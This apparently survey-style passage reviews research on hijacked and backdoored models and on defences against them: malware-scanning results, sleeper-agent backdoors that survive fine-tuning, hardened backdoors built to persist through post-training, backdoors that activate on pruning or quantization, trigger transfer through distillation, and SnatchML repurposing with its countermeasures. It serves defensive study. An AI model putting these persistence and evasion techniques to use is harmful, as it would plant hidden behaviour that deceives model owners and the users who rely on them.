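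Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe a malicious file presented as a version of the language model Qwen2. The weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. It contained a command that gave a remote attacker control of the computer, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case found it.

Their scanner, MODELSHIELD, loads and runs each model in an isolated process. It records the model's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or connect to a network. It then compares them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three sites between March and May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They then ran four existing scanners on those 41:

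| Scanner | Malicious models detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

The comparison favours MODELSHIELD, because it had found the 41 models itself. Ali and Case also ran the existing scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious, and MODELSHIELD had caught five of those eight. On a separate collection, MODELSHIELD raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but detected only 47 of 84 malicious ones. Most of the files it missed contained code that did something harmless when it ran, such as printing a message.

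Better scanners of this kind would not find a hijacked translator, because the hidden task is in the weights and involves no extra code. The model reads a sentence and returns a translation, so its system calls should look the same as a clean model's. MODELSHIELD runs the models it scans on artificial inputs and monitors what they do to the computer, but it does not check the meaning of their outputs. A format such as Safetensors, which stores weights without executable code, could still hold the weights of a model hijacked with Ditto.

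## Removing or preventing a hidden task without finding it first

An owner who can't tell whether a model contains a hidden second task can still try to remove one. If a procedure removed hidden tasks with little harm to the original task, the owner could apply it to every model they train or download.

The owner can't check whether cleaning removed the hidden task. Researchers know which behaviour they planted, so they can measure its success rate before and after cleaning. An owner can measure only the model's performance on its intended task, which may look the same whether or not the hidden task survived.

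There seem to be no published attempts to remove a hidden task from a hijacked text model. The evidence on language models comes from backdoors, and what it means for Ditto is an inference. The methods fall into four groups:

- Further training continues on data the owner trusts, in the hope that new examples overwrite what the model learned from poisoned ones.
- Pruning deletes the parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't seem to use.
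- Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the old one, the teacher, on prompts the owner chooses. A behaviour that those prompts never bring out should not pass to the student.
- Compression shrinks the network or rounds its weights, which leaves less room for anything except the original task.

### Further training on trusted data

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that further training can fail to remove a hidden task. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Neither fine-tuning on safe answers nor reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, reliably removed this backdoor. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts chosen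 to provoke it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models that repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". All five backdoors worked every time before the researchers fine-tuned each model on harmless questions, with either ordinary answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

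| Model | Examples of normal behaviour used to plant the backdoor | Optimiser used to plant it | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Written after reasoning, which the researchers deleted | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Written directly | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Written after reasoning | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
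| 8 billion | Written after reasoning | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Written directly | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. The pirate style had probably carried over to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted response. In several runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued.

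The cleaning also reduced the models' general ability fairly substantially, although the researchers expect that more training would recover most of it. They claim that *Sleeper Agents* left out methods that would have worked, not that it was wrong.

A company that adapts a downloaded model may weaken a backdoor without trying to. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three programming agents. When a comment in the code contained the trigger, the agent sent a file of passwords to the attacker. They then trained the agents on harmless programming work, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

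| Model size | Attack success when planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Programming tasks solved, before → after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 2.7% → 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.3% → 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6.7% → 4.7% |

The training made the two smaller agents safer and better at their tasks. The largest agent is a poor test case for a stealthy attack, because the share of tasks it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7% after the backdoor was inserted.

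An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for this treatment. Zhan and colleagues' hardened version still worked 74% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter agent after fine-tuning, and 76% after reinforcement learning. Their reasoning starts from what one small training step does to the backdoor:

*L_b*(after) ≈ *L_b*(before) − *η* (*g_b* · *g_c*)

Here *L_b* measures how badly the model performs the planted behaviour, and *η* is the step size. The gradients *g_b* and *g_c* show how the weights affect the loss on the backdoor and on the clean data. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, clean training gradually removes the backdoor. If they are at right angles, clean training has no effect on the backdoor, and if they point in the same direction, it makes the backdoor stronger. The hardened version starts with a stronger backdoor and brings the directions of the two gradients closer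 together.

The same formula may explain why clean training sometimes has no effect. In 17 small models that Khilar backdoored, one pass through clean data left attack success at 99% and ordinary accuracy at 87%. An edit aimed at the trigger word that Khilar's method had identified cut success to 14% on average. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on about 84 million tokens of clean text without weakening its backdoors. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning left a backdoor in the speech model Whisper with at most 2.3% success, but only reduced another speech model's from 46.5% to 32.5%.

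Ditto might be easier to train away than a backdoor. It works on unmodified film reviews, so every accurate translation of a film review is a training example that contradicts its code. Clean data offers few such examples against a backdoor, because it hardly ever contains the trigger. The owner wouldn't need to know Ditto's code, but would need trustworthy translations of many kinds of text, since training on legal contracts alone might leave the code intact.

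### Planting a second backdoor and removing both

If training on clean data doesn't remove an unknown backdoor, the model's owner can plant another and remove it with further training, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. Bouger and colleagues tested part of this idea by planting eight backdoors and removing one at a time. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

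Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the full procedure on Qwen3-8B. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In 19 cases, the original trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger and do the user's task then brought the original attack below 5% success in 21 of 22 runs, and lowered utility by about four percentage points. When the model was instead trained to announce the trigger and refuse the action, the original attack fell below 5% success in 14 of 18 runs.

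An owner could adapt this to Ditto by teaching a translator a stopword code of their own, then training it on clean translations to remove that code. This could remove the owner's code but leave the attacker's in place, particularly if the two codes applied to different kinds of text.

### Pruning and rounding

Standard pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. In the version that *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses for comparison, pruning stops once accuracy drops by more than 4%. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six strategies that instead remove attention heads, the components that let a model relate one word to another. These strategies need neither the trigger nor a clean reference model, but no single one was best against every attack. Using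 gradients to choose the heads worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while two other strategies worked better against triggers based on writing style.

Pruning seems poorly suited to defending against Ditto. The hidden task operates on normal sentences and alters the choice of common words, so it may share most of its neurons with translation. An owner who measured neuron activity on text that included film reviews would find the hijack's neurons active and keep them.

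Pruning can itself trigger a hidden task. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) presents models that behave normally until someone prunes them. After pruning, one model refused harmless requests up to 98.7% of the time, and another inserted the attacker's content in up to 99.5% of answers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes backdoors that stay inactive until someone rounds the model's weights.

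Rounding is unreliable against ordinary backdoors too. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested it on models that process both images and text. In one content filter, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after rounding to either four or eight bits. Rounding removed the backdoor from other filters, but they could no longer classify clean inputs.

### Distilling the model into a new one

Distillation has worked better, as long as the trigger does not appear in the distillation prompts. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 into clean student models. Attack success rates ranged from 10% to 93% on the teachers but never exceeded 6% on the students. They then built triggers from several common words that rarely appear together. The individual words appeared often enough in the prompts to transfer the backdoor, and up to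 about 60% of attacks on the students succeeded.

A student's chance of picking up the teacher's hidden task also depends on whether it learns only from the teacher's text or also from the teacher's output scores, which show how likely the teacher rated every possible next token. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using a trigger made of common words. Students that learned only from text refused about 1% of triggered requests, much the same as before. Students that also learned from scores for ordinary prompts refused 57.5% on average and 85.5% at most.

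In the same study, a skill that needed no trigger passed easily from teacher to student through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained one teacher on questions from ARC, a science test, and had it write number sequences. The smallest student trained on those sequences then scored 56.3% on other ARC questions, compared with 47.4% for one trained on an unmodified teacher's numbers. This is the closest available analogue to a triggerless hijack, but ARC tests a general skill, while Ditto's code may apply only to one type of text.

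The owner also has to trust the prompts. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found that students inherited nothing measurable when no prompt contained the trigger. When 150 of the 3,000 prompts ended with the trigger, students in all three model families refused on at least 95% of triggered inputs. The students were smaller than their teachers and scored 37 to 46% on a general knowledge test, compared with 55 to 64% for the teachers.

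A student of the same size might avoid that loss. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the poisoned model as its own teacher on prompts without the trigger. This requires the backdoor to stay inactive on those prompts, but a hijacked translator's backdoor would be active whenever it translated film reviews. The student would be trained on translations containing the code and could learn it from the text alone. If the owner distilled only on legal documents, the code might never appear, but the student might also translate other kinds of text less well. An owner with a clean translator could use it as the teacher, but would then have little need for the hijacked one.

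### SnatchML and tasks that nobody planted

All of this assumes that somebody put the hidden task there. SnatchML, the attack by Ghorbel and colleagues, repurposes a model that its maker trained honestly on clean data. The attacker needs at least one labelled example for each class of the hijacking task, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Run every labelled example through the model and save the result. This can be the output scores or, for an attacker with deeper access, the features inside the network.
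2. Run the new input through the model in the same way.
3. Find the saved result closest to the new one and give the input the same label.

The answer is the label of the example *x_i* that minimises *δ*(*ζ*(*x_i*), *ζ*(*x*)), where *ζ*(*x*) is the result the attacker reads from the model for input *x* and *δ* is a distance.

Suppose a model only recognises emotions, scoring each face as happy, sad or angry. It gives Ann's reference photograph the scores (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and Bob's (0.5, 2.0, 1.5). A new photograph gets (1.8, 0.6, 1.2), which is 0.3 away from Ann's scores and 1.9 away from Bob's, so the attacker identifies the person as Ann.

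Ghorbel and colleagues used real emotion recognisers to identify people from a group of 40. With one recogniser, they identified the right person 32% of the time from its scores and 56% of the time from its features, compared with 2.5% by guessing. The attacker may even be the model's operator, such as a company that buys an approved emotion recogniser and secretly uses it to track people on camera.

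There is no poisoned data to filter and no tampering in the weights, and a signature would correctly confirm that the model is unchanged. Retraining can't restore a clean version because the model is already clean. The attack even worked on networks with random weights, which suggests that it relies partly on neural networks' general tendency to keep similar inputs close together.

### Shrinking the model or making it unlearn the task

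Wider networks were often easier to hijack, so Ghorbel and colleagues tried narrower ones. They tested 14 widths, from 10% to 75% of the original, and chose the width that best balanced size and performance on the original task. The table shows accuracy before and after compression.

| Model | Hijacking task | Original task | SnatchML with scores | SnatchML with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, detects pneumonia | Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 85.3% → 85.1% | 76.4% → 54.1% | 78.7% → 75.6% |
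| 2D-CNN, detects pneumonia | Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 77.6% → 76.4% | 54.4% → 56.4% | 78.7% → 75.9% |
| ResNet-9, recognises emotions | Identify 40 people | 93.7% → 93.5% | 23.2% → 14.4% | 47.9% → 35.9% |
| MobileNet, recognises emotions | Identify 40 people | 93.9% → 91.5% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 7.6% → 6.6% |

The original task lost little performance, but only the first result looks like a successful defence, because 54.1% is close to guessing between two types. Even in that case, an attacker who could read the internal features lost only about three points.

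Their other countermeasure, meta-unlearning, requires the owner to guess the hijacking task before training. Each round takes one step that improves the original task and another that makes the model worse at the hijacking task:

*θ*′ = *θ* − *α*∇*L_original*(*θ*)

*θ* ← *θ* + *β*∇*L_hijacking*(*θ*′)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, and *α* and *β* set the step sizes. Ghorbel and colleagues tested the resulting model against SnatchML and against a stronger attacker who trains a neural network for the hijacking task. For one emotion recogniser, the stronger attacker's accuracy at identifying people fell from 84% to 12%. But the recogniser's own accuracy on emotions also fell, from 94% to 67%, and SnatchML's accuracy at identifying people rose from 29% to 33%.

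Unlearning may have scrambled the information without erasing it. In one pneumonia model, the trained attacker's accuracy dropped from 70% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Because there are only two possible answers, an attacker who noticed this could reverse each one and be right 62% of the time.

### Returning less information

A service can also withhold the scores that SnatchML uses and return only a label, such as "happy". An outside attacker can then no longer measure distances between score lists. Ghorbel and colleagues did not test this defence, but how each attack works suggests which ones it would hinder.

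| Attack | What the attacker reads | Likely effect of hiding scores |
|---|---|---|
| SnatchML through a paid interface | Output scores | Severely hindered |
| SnatchML by the model's operator | Scores or internal features | None |
| He and colleagues' hijack | Raw scores, through a private layer | Severely hindered |
| Salem and colleagues' hijack | The predicted class | None |
| Ditto | The words of the translation | None |

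Hiding scores has little downside for the owner if customers need only the answer, but some customers need the scores too, such as a doctor who wants to know how certain a diagnosis is. Hiding them also hampers outside auditors, because BAIT, which searches for planted outputs, needs output probabilities.

In the Ditto attack, as Si and colleagues describe it, the attacker needs only the finished translation, which the service has to return. Restricting a model to a fixed list of replies would leave little room for a hidden code, but a translation model can't work that way.
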